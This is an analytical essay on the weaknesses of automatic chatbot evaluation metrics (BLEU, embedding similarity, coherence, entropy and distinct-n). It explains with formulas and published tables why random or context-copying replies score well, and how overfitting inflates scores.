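The rise from BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 is an artefact of the implementation. The cause of the reversals on the longer versions is less clear. Over-generous smoothing certainly helped the random responses, because it gave any response with one matching word a large BLEU-4 score, whatever the word was. But the German calculation suggests that the brevity penalty may produce some reversals by itself.

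The further training that Csaky and Recski suggested might well raise the models' BLEU scores, but it would not make the scores of random responses more sensible. BLEU's average rises when a stricter requirement is added, which is a fault in the metric that training the models cannot correct.

Rescoring the responses would settle most of this. Csaky and Recski released their data, trained models and training scripts, so other researchers could regenerate the responses and compute BLEU as its inventors intended, by summing the matches over the whole test set before dividing. Smoothing would then be needed only if the whole set had no matching 4-gram. The brevity penalty would apply once, to the total length, so it would barely lower the score of random responses that are about as long as the references on average. The German models with short responses would still lose most of their score.

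Smoothing affects BLEU-1 less than the other versions. NLTK gives a response zero if none of its words match, and otherwise BLEU-1 uses only the real matches and the brevity penalty. Random responses had BLEU-1 scores 14% below the unfiltered model on Twitter, and 10% and 12% below the two German models. This order is right, but an unrelated human sentence would get most of the models' score. A bug fix can't change that, because BLEU-1 gives "i", "you" and the full stop as much weight as the words that make a reply relevant.

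## Embedding similarity to the reference

BLEU gives no credit for making the same point as the reference in different words. Embedding metrics were meant to fix this by replacing each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near that word in a large body of text. "Taxi" and "cab" appear in similar sentences, so they get similar embeddings, and a response that contains one can match a reference that contains the other.

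Random responses still score well, and on Twitter they beat all three trained models on one of the three embedding metrics. Most of the score comes from something that nearly all sentences have in common, and none of it comes from smoothing.

### How the three metrics work

All three metrics use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

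Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues give the formulas. Below, *R* stands for the words of the reference, *C* for those of the candidate, and e(*w*) for the vector of word *w*.

The embedding average takes the mean of the word vectors in each text and compares the two means:

avg(*R*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ e(*w*), summed over the words in *R*

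score = cos(avg(*R*), avg(*C*))

Vector extrema also builds one vector per text. In each dimension, it keeps the value furthest from zero among all the words, with its sign:

ext_d(*R*) = the e_d(*w*) with the largest |e_d(*w*)| among the words in *R*

score = cos(ext(*R*), ext(*C*))

The idea is that common words appear in so many contexts that their vectors end up near the origin, while more informative words lie further out. So keeping only the extreme values should drop the common words.

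Greedy matching never builds a vector for the whole text. It pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. The result depends on which text comes first, so the metric does this in both directions and takes the mean:

G(*R*, *C*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ max cos(e(*w*), e(*v*)), summed over *w* in *R*, with the maximum over *v* in *C*

score = [G(*R*, *C*) + G(*C*, *R*)] / 2

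Greedy matching came from tutoring software, where it compared students' answers with model answers.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks how a colleague got to work. The reference is "i drove", and the random response is "we ate". Real word vectors usually have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. The invented vectors below put the two pronouns close together and the two verbs far apart.

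| Word | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| i | (2, 1) |
| drove | (1, 2) |
| we | (3, 1) |
| ate | (1, −2) |

For the embedding average, the mean of "i drove" is (1.5, 1.5) and the mean of "we ate" is (2, −0.5). Their cosine is 0.51.

Vector extrema takes the value furthest from zero in each dimension. This gives (2, 2) for "i drove" and (3, −2) for "we ate", because −2 is further from zero than 1. The cosine of these two vectors is 0.20.

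Greedy matching pairs "i" with "we" at 0.99. It also pairs "drove" with "we", at 0.71, because the similarity between "drove" and "ate" is −0.60. The mean in this direction is 0.85. In the other direction, "we" pairs with "i" at 0.99 and "ate" pairs with "i" at 0, its highest similarity to either word, so the mean is 0.49. The final score is the average of the two means, 0.67.

An irrelevant reply that shares no words with the reference would score zero on BLEU-1, but it scores between 0.20 and 0.67 on the embedding metrics. Most of that score comes from the pronouns. Extrema gives the lowest score because the verbs determine the second dimension of both vectors.

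### What random responses scored

The table gives the published averages for models trained on unfiltered data. The Gutenberg figures come from *The Gutenberg Dialog Dataset for Neural Conversational Modeling* (2019), an earlier student report on the book dialogues in which Csáky tested a transformer on held-out text from the same books. The other figures are from the 2019 study by Csaky and colleagues.

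| Test data | Responses | Length | Average | Extrema | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter | Model | 20.6 | 0.643 | 0.395 | 0.591 |
| Twitter | Random | 14.0 | 0.681 | 0.334 | 0.543 |
| Cornell | Model | 8.1 | 0.667 | 0.451 | 0.635 |
| Cornell | Random | 13.4 | 0.623 | 0.386 | 0.601 |
| DailyDialog | Model at the validation minimum | 8.6 | 0.540 | 0.497 | 0.552 |
| DailyDialog | Model after 150 epochs | 11.5 | 0.655 | 0.607 | 0.640 |
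| DailyDialog | Random | 13.5 | 0.531 | 0.452 | 0.481 |
| Gutenberg | Model | 17.4 | 0.665 | 0.472 | 0.641 |
| Gutenberg | Random | 24.3 | 0.704 | 0.397 | 0.615 |

Random responses outscore a model only on the embedding average. This happens on Twitter and Gutenberg, and the two models trained on filtered Twitter data also score below random, at 0.657 and 0.644. On DailyDialog, random responses score 0.531, a figure Csaky and colleagues also give on their poster, while two models trained on filtered data score 0.524 and 0.526 at the validation minimum. On Cornell, random responses score below all three models on all three metrics, though one model trained on filtered data leads by only 0.004 on the embedding average.

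The later study by Csaky and Recski shows the same pattern on DailyDialog. Three models trained first on film subtitles scored 0.461, 0.486 and 0.491 on the embedding average, while random responses scored 0.496. All three models scored higher than random responses on extrema and greedy matching. In the seven-language experiment, random responses scored lower than both models on greedy matching in every language.

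Csáky suggested two reasons for the Gutenberg result: the metrics are inadequate, and in such a large test set, some random responses are bound to match their references very well. The second reason can't explain a higher average, because as a test set grows, poor matches increase in the same proportion as lucky ones.

### Why unrelated responses score far above zero

A simplified model accounts for the high scores. Suppose that every word vector is the sum of a part *u*, which is the same for all words, and a random part that differs from word to word:

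e(*w*) = *u* + noise

The noise represents everything specific to a word, including its meaning. If it averages zero, is independent between words, and is spread over many dimensions, the noise vectors of two different words are nearly at right angles. The ratio *s* is the variance of the noise divided by the squared length of *u*, the part that words share. If *s* is 8, the noise in a single word is much larger than the shared part, and two unrelated words have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 8), or 0.11.

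Averaging changes this. The mean of *n* words still contains the whole of *u*, but the noise partly cancels and its variance falls to *s*/*n*. The squared length of the mean vector is therefore 1 + *s*/*n*, in units of the squared length of *u*. The noise in two unrelated responses contributes almost nothing to their dot product, which leaves only the shared part, with a value of 1. For responses of *n* and *m* words, the cosine is about

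1 / √((1 + *s*/*n*)(1 + *s*/*m*))

With *s* = 8, two unrelated 14-word responses score 0.64, and an eight-word response scores 0.56 against an unrelated 14-word one. Neither score reflects similarity in meaning. The longer response scores higher only because more of its noise cancels out.

Even real similarity adds little to this. If two 14-word responses have two words in common, their score rises from 0.64 to 0.69.

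The formula assumes that all the words in a response are different. Repeated words have the same noise, so it doesn't cancel. A 20-word response that repeats a four-word phrase five times has the same mean vector as the phrase alone. It therefore scores 0.46 against a 14-word reference, while a response of 20 different words would score 0.67.

### How far length explains the results

The published scores allow a rough check of the formula. For each dataset, the random row determines *s*, and the formula then predicts the score of an unrelated response of the dialogue model's average length. The check is rough because real responses vary widely in length.

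| Test data | *s* | Random | Model, predicted from length | Model, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter | 6.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Cornell | 8.0 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| DailyDialog, validation minimum | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Gutenberg | 10.2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The predicted score for Gutenberg is 0.666 and the actual score is 0.665, so length alone could account for the model's deficit there. But Gutenberg is the only one of the four datasets where length correctly predicts whether the model scores above or below random. On Twitter, the model wrote longer responses than people did, which predicts a score above random, but it scored below. On Cornell and DailyDialog, it wrote shorter responses than people did but scored above random.

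Length better explains differences between similar chatbots. Across Csaky and colleagues' ten DailyDialog models, the correlation between average response length and embedding average is 0.84 at the validation minimum. Removing replies that follow many different utterances raised the embedding average from 0.540 to 0.570, but it also raised the average length from 8.6 words to 10.9. The formula predicts a gain of 0.032 from the extra words alone, slightly more than the 0.030 observed. The greedy matching score rose by only 0.002. The filtered model may still be better, but its higher embedding average is poor evidence of that.

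Liu and colleagues split 100 Twitter responses into two groups by how far their length differed from the reference's. The group with smaller differences averaged 0.659 on the embedding average and the other 0.625, a gap that was not statistically significant. This seems to contradict the length effect, possibly because the group with larger differences combined responses that were much too short with ones that were much too long. In the simplified model, the short ones lose points and the long ones gain them, so the two effects partly cancel.

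One of their results fits the model less well. On the Ubuntu technical-support chats, one neural network scored only 0.130 on the embedding average, far below the other systems. With *s* = 8, even a one-word reply to a 14-word reference should score about 0.27. Perhaps many of that network's words had no useful vector. Either way, a string of words is not guaranteed a high score.

### Repetition, rare words and frequency weighting

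Repetition could explain the Twitter result. For the model to score 0.643 with the Twitter value of *s*, its 20.6 words would have to cancel noise only as well as ten different words do. One filtered model averaged 29 words per response and scored 0.644, which also corresponds to about ten different words. Models of this type can repeat themselves. Several of Csáky's sample responses from the Gutenberg model consist of "i don't know" repeated.

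Word weighting could have a similar effect. In one example from Liu and colleagues, someone tweeted that they felt very sad, and a candidate response was "i'm just so happy for you". The embedding metrics scored it highly, but people did not. Liu and colleagues blamed the frequent word "i" and the closeness of "happy" to "welcome", a word in the reference. People liked another response, a short thank-you, but the metrics did not capture its resemblance to a longer thank-you in the reference. Liu and colleagues suggested giving more weight to important words.

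Csaky and colleagues used such a weighting. Before averaging, they multiplied each word's vector by

0.001 / (0.001 + p(*w*))

where p(*w*) is the word's share of all words in the data. A word that makes up 5% of the text keeps 2% of its vector, and one that makes up 0.01% keeps 91%. Random responses still beat every Twitter model on the embedding average, so down-weighting common words did not prevent the reversal.

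The weighting may even have contributed to it. If one word in a response has a much larger weight than the rest, it dominates the mean, and little of its noise cancels. For example, if nine words in a ten-word response each make up 1% of the text and the tenth makes up 0.01%, the weighted response cancels noise about as well as 3.3 equally weighted words. Chatbots that mostly use very common words, with an occasional rarer one, would lose the most. On Twitter, the reported word entropies imply that a typical word in the model's responses made up about 0.8% of the training text, compared with 0.1% for a typical word in the random responses.

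The same argument makes the Cornell result harder to explain, since the model used common words there too. To reach 0.667, its responses must have had something else in common with the references. Relevance is a doubtful explanation because the model used about five different words for every 10,000 it produced, compared with 460 for the random responses. With so few words, it must have given nearly the same reply to many contexts.

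An irrelevant reply can still score above random if its words are typical of the dataset. In the simplified model, the embedding of the highest-scoring irrelevant response would point along the shared direction with no noise. Against a Cornell reference of average length, that response would score 0.79, compared with 0.62 for a random response.

This may be why the order differs between datasets. Film characters use fairly predictable words, so a stock reply has a good chance of resembling the reference. It is less likely to resemble a tweet, since tweets are full of names, slang and unusual spellings. By word entropy, the references were most predictable on Cornell, followed by DailyDialog, Gutenberg and Twitter. The models beat random responses on Cornell and DailyDialog but lost to them on Gutenberg and Twitter. Four datasets are too few to establish this explanation, but scoring one fixed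 reply against every reference could test it.

### Why extrema and greedy matching kept the expected order

Vector extrema takes the most extreme value in each dimension instead of averaging, so noise doesn't cancel. Adding words to a response makes these values more extreme, and the part that the embeddings share stays small by comparison. Random responses therefore score much lower on extrema than on the embedding average in all four datasets, and they benefit less from being long.

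Greedy matching compares each reference word with its closest word in the candidate, which favors longer candidates because they offer more chances of a close match. It also compares each candidate word with its closest word in the reference. When a model's response uses mostly common words, many of them will also appear in the reference, each with a similarity of exactly 1. A random tweet contains more names and rare words that have no close counterpart in the reference. Like BLEU-1, greedy matching gives common and rare words equal weight.

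The models' lead over random responses on greedy matching could therefore come partly from their plain vocabulary. A stricter control would shuffle the chatbot's own responses among the contexts. This would keep length, vocabulary and repetition the same and remove only the link to the conversation, so any fall in the score would be due to that link. For the Cornell model, which has a tiny vocabulary, the fall might be close to zero.

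### The same responses with different scores

These scores also depend on details unrelated to the responses. Csáky reports the same DailyDialog baseline in two tables. All 13 of its length, entropy, divergence, BLEU and repetition scores are identical in both, so the responses are almost certainly the same, but its embedding average is 0.663 in one table and 0.520 in the other. Csáky gives no reason for the difference, though a change in the word vectors or in the word frequencies used for weighting would explain it.

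Scores for random responses on DailyDialog vary in the same way. They averaged 0.531 in the 2019 study, 0.666 in Csáky's report and 0.496 in the Gutenberg study, although the responses' length and BLEU scores hardly differed. The values of *s* fitted above therefore depend partly on the set-up, and comparing them between datasets is risky.

The set-up can also affect the order. In Csáky's report, random responses scored slightly higher than the baseline on the embedding average, 0.666 to 0.663. In the Gutenberg study by Csaky and Recski, a baseline with nearly the same length and BLEU scores scored higher than random responses, 0.519 to 0.496. The baseline scored higher on extrema and greedy matching in both. Random responses' scores are therefore a fair comparison only if they were calculated with the same vectors and weights.

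### Removing the shared direction

If a shared direction causes the high baseline, the obvious remedy is to remove it. Csaky and colleagues took their frequency weighting from a 2017 method by Arora, Liang and Ma. That method's second step finds the direction the sentence vectors have most in common and subtracts each vector's component along it. The formula Csaky and colleagues give includes only the weighting.

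In the simplified model, subtracting *u* reduces the expected score of two unrelated responses to zero, whatever their length. Two shared words would then raise the expected score of two 14-word responses from 0 to 0.14, compared with an increase from 0.64 to 0.69 before the subtraction. Real word vectors, however, probably have several shared directions, for example one for questions and one for polite phrases, and removing a single direction would leave the others.

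Newer embeddings can make the problem worse. Contextual embeddings, which language models such as BERT produce, give a word a different vector in each sentence. These vectors often lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. This corresponds to a small *s* in the simplified model. With *s* = 1, two unrelated words score 0.50 and two unrelated 14-word responses score 0.93. BERTScore, which pairs contextual embeddings much as greedy matching does, has this kind of compressed scale, and its developers offer a rescaled version that subtracts a baseline.

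Liu and colleagues expected vectors that represent a whole sentence to work better than averages of word vectors, because an average ignores how the words combine. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. The researchers described the existing metrics as measuring whether a response is on the same topic as the reference, and a good sentence embedding should capture more than that.

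An embedding that captures meaning more accurately could well push the scores of random responses further down, since their meaning is usually far from the reference's. But it should also place two good replies further apart when they disagree, such as a yes and a no to the same invitation, so a good reply that differs from the reference will still lose points.

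## Scores that need no reference: coherence with the context, entropy and diversity

A coherence score compares the candidate reply with the context, and entropy and diversity scores use only the words the chatbot produces. None of these metrics uses a reference, so they can't penalize a good reply for differing from one.

### How the coherence score works

Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2018), in *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity*, introduced the coherence score because chatbots kept giving dull or unrelated replies. The score builds one vector for the context and one for the response by adding up word embeddings, and takes their cosine similarity:

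v(*x*) = Σ weight(*w*) e(*w*), summed over the words in *x*

coherence = cos(v(context), v(response))

Xu and colleagues gave names, punctuation and very common words such as articles a weight of 0, and all other words a weight of 1. They used the previous three turns as the context. Csaky and colleagues used only the previous turn, apparently with the same word vectors and frequency weighting as for their embedding average. If so, their coherence score is the embedding average with the context in place of the reference.

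Coherence with the context also has a high baseline, because averaged word vectors share a large component whatever the sentences mean. Random responses scored 0.530 against the context and 0.531 against the reference on DailyDialog, and 0.622 and 0.623 on Cornell. A random response is equally unrelated to both texts, so these scores are roughly what any two unrelated sentences from the same dataset would get.

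The table gives the average coherence scores. The models in the first three rows were trained on unfiltered data. The last row, from the Gutenberg study by Csaky and Recski, is for a transformer trained only on old books.

| Test data | Random | Human | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cornell | 0.622 | 0.655 | 0.671 |
| Twitter | 0.695 | 0.734 | 0.659 |
| DailyDialog, after 150 epochs | 0.530 | 0.602 | 0.567 |
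| DailyDialog, Gutenberg study | 0.493 | 0.572 | 0.579 |

Human responses score above random ones in every row, so the metric detects some of the link between a reply and its context. But the gap is only 0.033 on Cornell and never more than 0.079, which leaves little room for a model to score between the two. Only one of the four models does. On Cornell, the model trained on unfiltered data scored above the humans, while the two trained on filtered data scored below them, at 0.637 and 0.651. On Twitter, random responses scored higher than all three models, the best of which scored 0.673.

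### Why a chatbot can score higher than people

People often reply without mentioning the topic again. Xu and colleagues print examples from their film subtitles, sorted by coherence score. In one example scoring above 0.9, someone is told that they must be new in town and answers, "you call this a town?" In another, scoring below 0.4, someone insists that they have let a matter go, and the other person says, "it's all water under the bridge." That is a good reply, but its words have little to do with the ones before it. Csaky and colleagues likewise objected to using the score as a filter because many adequate responses are not similar to their context.

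Chatbots can also raise their scores by using words that are close to almost any context. The responses of the repetitive Cornell model that beat the humans were about equally close to the context (0.671) and to the human reply (0.667). A stock phrase made of typical film dialogue would produce this pattern.

Stock phrases don't always score well, though. In the Gutenberg study, two transformers trained on film subtitles repeated themselves almost as much, but had the lowest coherence scores on DailyDialog, 0.458 and 0.482. Both were below the score for random responses, probably because their stock phrases were less typical of the test data.

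The transformer trained on old books seems to have outscored the humans for a different reason. Its responses were closer to the context (0.579) than to the human reply (0.522), perhaps because it reused words from the context. The study doesn't report how often the models did this.

The coherence score also adds little to the embedding average. The two have a correlation of 0.98 across the ten DailyDialog models of 2019, taken at the point where they best predicted held-out replies. Some of this correlation could reflect relevance, since a relevant reply may resemble both the context and the reference. But coherence also has a correlation of 0.77 with average response length, so it probably shares the embedding average's bias towards long responses.

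### Copying the context

A chatbot can get the highest possible coherence score, 1, by repeating the context word for word, because the two vectors are then identical. With the weights that Xu and colleagues used, it could even leave out the articles and prepositions. Csaky and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 would mean a copied input, but they still treat higher scores as generally better because models tend to score below people.

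That reasoning works only while models stay below the human level. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues pushed a chatbot past that level by giving it a bonus for choosing words whose embeddings were similar to that of the other speaker's last turn. They also removed the most common shared direction from their sentence vectors, so unrelated sentences scored close to 0.

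In one example, someone asks the chatbot whether it often goes to get coffee. Without a bonus, it replies that it does when it isn't playing the piano, which has a similarity of −0.02. With a moderate bonus, it replies "I do, usually at starbucks", which scores 0.40. With the largest bonus, its reply trails off into a list of drinks and scores 0.72. Subtracting the shared direction had lowered the baseline, but the worst of the three replies still scored highest.

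The Starbucks reply is arguably better than the one about the piano, so more similarity can help up to a point. See and colleagues tested this by having more than 100 crowdworkers rate each version of the chatbot after chatting with it for six turns. They tried three sizes of bonus and one penalty for similar words, and none of these four settings scored better than using no bonus or penalty. Before the test, the researchers checked 100 examples themselves and found that the moderate setting made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. But the crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 on a four-point scale.

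This test shows that raising a similarity score can fail to improve the conversation. It doesn't isolate the effect of relevance, because the bonus also made the chatbot use rarer words, which See and colleagues suspect led to slightly nonsensical replies.

Some metrics that learn from data how well a response fits its context can also be fooled by repeating that context. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) looked for fixed strategies that such metrics score highly, and found that parroting the context worked against one version of a metric called USR. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) includes repeated context as one of the four kinds of attack in its benchmark for metrics that need no reference.

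### Filtering and testing with the same score

Xu and colleagues used the coherence score both to test chatbots and to choose their training data. They fitted a normal curve to the scores of their subtitle data (mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.22) and kept only pairs that scored at least 0.68. On that curve, about one pair in 40 would pass. They then trained the same kinds of chatbot on two million filtered pairs and on two million unfiltered pairs.

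The table shows the results for their simplest chatbot on unfiltered test data.

| Training data | Coherence | BLEU-1 | Distinct words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 0.293 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Filtered | 0.758 | 15.4% | 11.9% |

The human responses in the unfiltered data averaged 0.390. Xu and colleagues don't explain why this is so much higher than the mean of their fitted curve. If the scores are taken at face value, the second chatbot was almost twice as coherent as the people whose conversations it joined.

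The rise in coherence is close to guaranteed, because a chatbot trained only on high-scoring replies will tend to produce high-scoring replies, whether or not the score measures anything useful. Filtering for replies that mention animals, for example, would have increased the number of animal words in the chatbot's replies without necessarily making them better.

The other two columns are better evidence, because the filter did not select for them directly. The chatbot trained on filtered data repeated itself less and shared more words with the human replies, so the filter may well have helped. Xu and colleagues' more elaborate chatbots are harder to assess, because they took a desired coherence value as an input and were rewarded in training for matching it. The same coherence score therefore served as filter, training goal and test. Xu and colleagues left human evaluation to future work.

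### Entropy and divergence

Word entropy is meant to detect dull responses by measuring how rare their words are:

H = −(1/|*U*|) Σ log₂ p(*w*), summed over the words in *U*

Here |*U*| is the number of words in the response *U*, and p(*w*) is the word *w*'s share of the training text. A word that makes up half the text counts as 1 bit, and one that appears once in 1,024 words counts as 10 bits. Csaky and colleagues also calculate a version for word pairs.

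Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the chatbot's overall word frequencies with people's. For each human response *U*, Csaky and colleagues calculate

D = (1/|*U*|) Σ log₂ (p_human(*w*) / p_model(*w*)), summed over the words in *U*

and then average over all the responses. The result is 0 if the chatbot uses every word as often as people do, and it rises when the chatbot neglects words that people use. On DailyDialog, a model that used every word equally often would score 4.35. A word that the chatbot never uses would make the divergence infinite, so a program has to skip such words or assign them a small frequency.

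KL divergence compares overall word frequencies, so it can rank a chatbot that is always wrong above one that is usually right. Suppose people answer "yes" to half of a set of questions and "no" to the other half. A chatbot that always gives the opposite answer has the same word frequencies as people, so its divergence is 0. Another chatbot says "yes" to all the questions that people answer with "yes", and to half of the others. It is right three times out of four, but its divergence is 0.21.

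If someone shuffled all the human responses in a test set among the contexts, the conversations would become nonsense, but entropy and divergence wouldn't change because the words would be the same. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 wouldn't change either, since they divide the number of different words or word pairs in a set of responses by the total number.

Random responses are almost such a shuffle, but they come from the training data. The table gives the scores from 2019. For DailyDialog, it shows the model trained for 150 epochs.

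| Test data | Responses | Word entropy | KL divergence | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DailyDialog | Model | 7.98 | 0.036 | 0.0465 | 0.297 |
| DailyDialog | Random | 8.40 | 0.030 | 0.0577 | 0.379 |
| DailyDialog | Human | 8.39 | 0 | 0.0488 | 0.362 |
| Cornell | Model | 6.55 | 2.29 | 0.00047 | 0.0010 |
| Cornell | Random | 8.26 | 0.03 | 0.046 | 0.32 |
| Cornell | Human | 8.18 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.31 |
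| Twitter | Model | 6.89 | 2.28 | 0.0021 | 0.0062 |
| Twitter | Random | 9.81 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.54 |
| Twitter | Human | 9.78 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.53 |

On DailyDialog, random and human responses have almost the same word entropy, 8.40 and 8.39, which is correct for a measure that ignores the context. Random responses also score higher than the models' responses on all four measures, again correctly, because the models' wording was less varied. The only error would be to read a high score as a sign that the responses fit the conversation.

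The random responses even score slightly higher than the human ones on distinct-1 and distinct-2, probably because they are drawn from many more conversations and so cover more topics. Many of the human responses in a test set come from the same conversations, where the speakers keep returning to the same topic words.

Higher entropy is not always better either. See and colleagues also varied how rare their chatbot's words were. At the most extreme setting, its reply to a law student was a string of unrelated names and foreign words. People found the chatbot most engaging when its words were about as rare as those in the human data. The human score is therefore a better target for entropy than the maximum, though a chatbot can also match it with irrelevant replies.

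### Why distinct-n depends on the size of the test

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 to measure whether a new way of choosing responses produced more variety. On film subtitles, four stock phrases, including "I don't know", made up 32% of the basic chatbot's responses. The two scores count the distinct words and distinct word pairs in the responses, then divide by the total number of words so that long responses don't have an advantage.

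Even in that study, the most diverse system was not the best. On Twitter, the translation-based system by Ritter and colleagues had a distinct-1 of 0.098, compared with 0.051 for the new method, but judges preferred the new method's responses on a sample of 1,000 messages. Their instructions were to favour specific responses over generic ones, which should have helped the system with more varied wording if its responses had been relevant.

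Dividing by the total number of words also creates a problem. Suppose a chatbot gives these four replies, each with one new word after the first:

| Replies so far | Total words | Different words | Distinct-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i like tea | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| + i like coffee | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| + i like milk | 9 | 5 | 0.56 |
| + i like juice | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |

The chatbot's score has halved, although its replies are no duller. If it continued like this, the score would approach one third, and once it ran out of new drinks to name, the score would fall towards zero. This happens because every reply adds to the total number of words, while the supply of new words is limited.

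Csaky and colleagues saw the ratio fall in human data as well, and warned against comparing scores from different test sets. Their later seven-language experiment shows how misleading such a comparison would be. Human responses had a distinct-1 of 0.249 in Portuguese and 0.0089 in English, mainly because the English test set was much larger. Word endings vary more in Portuguese, but that can hardly account for a 28-fold difference.

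Psychologists who used this ratio to study children's language had found the same problem decades earlier, when children who talked more got lower scores. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, cite work on it from 1944 and propose a correction for chatbots. Their score, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct, divides the number of different words by the number expected in a text of that length.

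To calculate the expected number, they assume that each word is an independent draw from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely words. The chance that a given word never appears in *C* draws is ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*C*. The expected number of different words is therefore *V* times the chance that a word does appear, which gives

EAD = *N* / (*V* [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*C*])

where *N* is the number of different words in the responses. Liu, Sabour and colleagues suggest a vocabulary of 30,522, the size of BERT's. A text of 1,000 words should then contain about 984 different words, so the corrected score is almost the same as distinct-1. A text of 100,000 words should contain about 29,400, so the corrected score is more than three times as high.

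Liu, Sabour and colleagues tested the correction on ten ways of generating responses. On DailyDialog, two of the ten had the same original score, but the one with longer replies got a higher corrected score and higher human ratings. Across all ten, the correction raised the score's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on DailyDialog and from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles.

These gains are modest for a comparison of only ten methods, where a few changes of rank can shift the correlation a lot. Raters were also told not to count different words, because it is harder to add new words to a longer sentence. The correction is based on the same argument, so this instruction may have biased the ratings in its favour.

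The equal-likelihood assumption is also far from true of real language, where "i" and "you" turn up constantly. Liu, Sabour and colleagues found that the corrected score stayed stable on subtitles and Reddit but fell for longer texts on Twitter. In very large samples, the bias can reverse. DailyDialog's human test responses contain roughly 131,000 words, and the expected number of distinct words in a text that long is about 99% of the vocabulary. Adding responses would barely raise that number but would still add new words to the actual count, so the score would rise. It is still safest to compare chatbots on test sets of the same size.

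Researchers still use the original score, sometimes with adjustments. *Cohesive Conversations* (2024), a study of simulated conversations between software agents, applies the score to summaries of the dialogues because long utterances on one topic can hide how varied the conversations are.

### Why combining the scores doesn't help

Random responses have varied wording but low coherence, and the Cornell model had high coherence but little variety. A chatbot could score well on both coherence and variety without giving good replies. If it just repeated the previous turn, its coherence would be exactly 1. Its responses would also have nearly the same entropy, word frequencies and distinct scores as the human responses, because most turns in a conversation are both a reply to the turn before and the context for the turn after.

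A chatbot that copies the context would also do well on the embedding average. The metric would compare the context with the human reply, which is how the human coherence score is calculated. If Csaky and colleagues used the same vectors and weights for both metrics, as the matching scores for random responses suggest, the copying chatbot's embedding average would equal the coherence score in the human row.

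On Twitter it would score 0.734, compared with 0.657 for the best model and 0.681 for random responses. On Cornell it would score 0.655 and beat two of the three models. On DailyDialog it would score 0.602, above all ten models when they best predicted held-out replies. Those models overtook it only after 150 epochs of training, when they scored between 0.649 and 0.668.

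## Why scores kept rising after the models had overfitted

The DailyDialog models that scored well after 150 epochs had trained far beyond the usual stopping point, the minimum of the validation loss. To calculate this loss, developers hold back some conversations, called the validation set, and check during training how well the model predicts the replies in them:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln p(*w*), summed over the *N* words of the held-out replies

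Here p(*w*) is the probability the model gave to the word the person used. The loss falls while the model learns patterns that also hold in new conversations. It rises again once the model overfits, meaning that it mostly learns details of its training conversations.

Csaky and colleagues trained their unfiltered DailyDialog model for 300,000 steps, or about 640 epochs. Validation loss was lowest after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, but the embedding metrics and coherence rose until 80,000 to 100,000 steps and did not fall afterwards. At about 470 steps per epoch, 150 epochs is about 70,000 steps, at least three times as many as the model needed to reach its lowest validation loss. Their conference slides list "Overfitting = better on automatic metrics" as one of two takeaways.

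### The margin over random responses

The table compares the unfiltered model at the two stages with random responses. The last column counts all ten models, including the nine trained on filtered data.

| Metric | Random | Model at the loss minimum | Model after 150 epochs | Models below random at the loss minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-1 | 0.090 | 0.142 | 0.333 | 0 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.121 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0 |
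| BLEU-3 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.328 | 4 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.315 | 5 |
| Embedding average | 0.531 | 0.540 | 0.655 | 2 |
| Vector extrema | 0.452 | 0.497 | 0.607 | 0 |
| Greedy matching | 0.481 | 0.552 | 0.640 | 0 |
| Coherence | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.567 | 2 |

This comparison spans two tables because Csaky and colleagues report the random scores only beside the 150-epoch models, but both tables use the same test set.

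At the loss minimum, the unfiltered model scores the same as random responses on BLEU-3 and lower on BLEU-4. Smoothing inflates both metrics, but the margin is also tiny on the embedding average and on coherence, where two filtered models score 0.524 and 0.529 against 0.530 for random responses. Only the overfitted models support the claim by Csaky and colleagues that random responses are significantly worse than those of any model on BLEU, the embedding metrics and coherence.

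The comparison also weakens their view that lower-quality data caused the reversals on Twitter, because random responses beat some of the DailyDialog models at the same stage of training.

The stopping point also affects how much the filtering appears to help. At the loss minimum, removing replies that follow many different utterances raised BLEU-1 by 13%, from 0.142 to 0.161. After 150 epochs, the same filter raised it by less than 2%, from 0.333 to 0.338.

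### Whether the overfitted replies were better

A model's loss can rise without its replies getting worse. The 2019 models always chose the most probable next word, whereas the loss depends on the probability of the word in the recorded reply. Suppose a model gives the recorded word a probability of 10% and a different but equally good word 20%. After more training, it gives them 0.1% and 99%. The loss on the recorded word has tripled, from 2.3 to 6.9, but the model still chooses the other word, as it did before.

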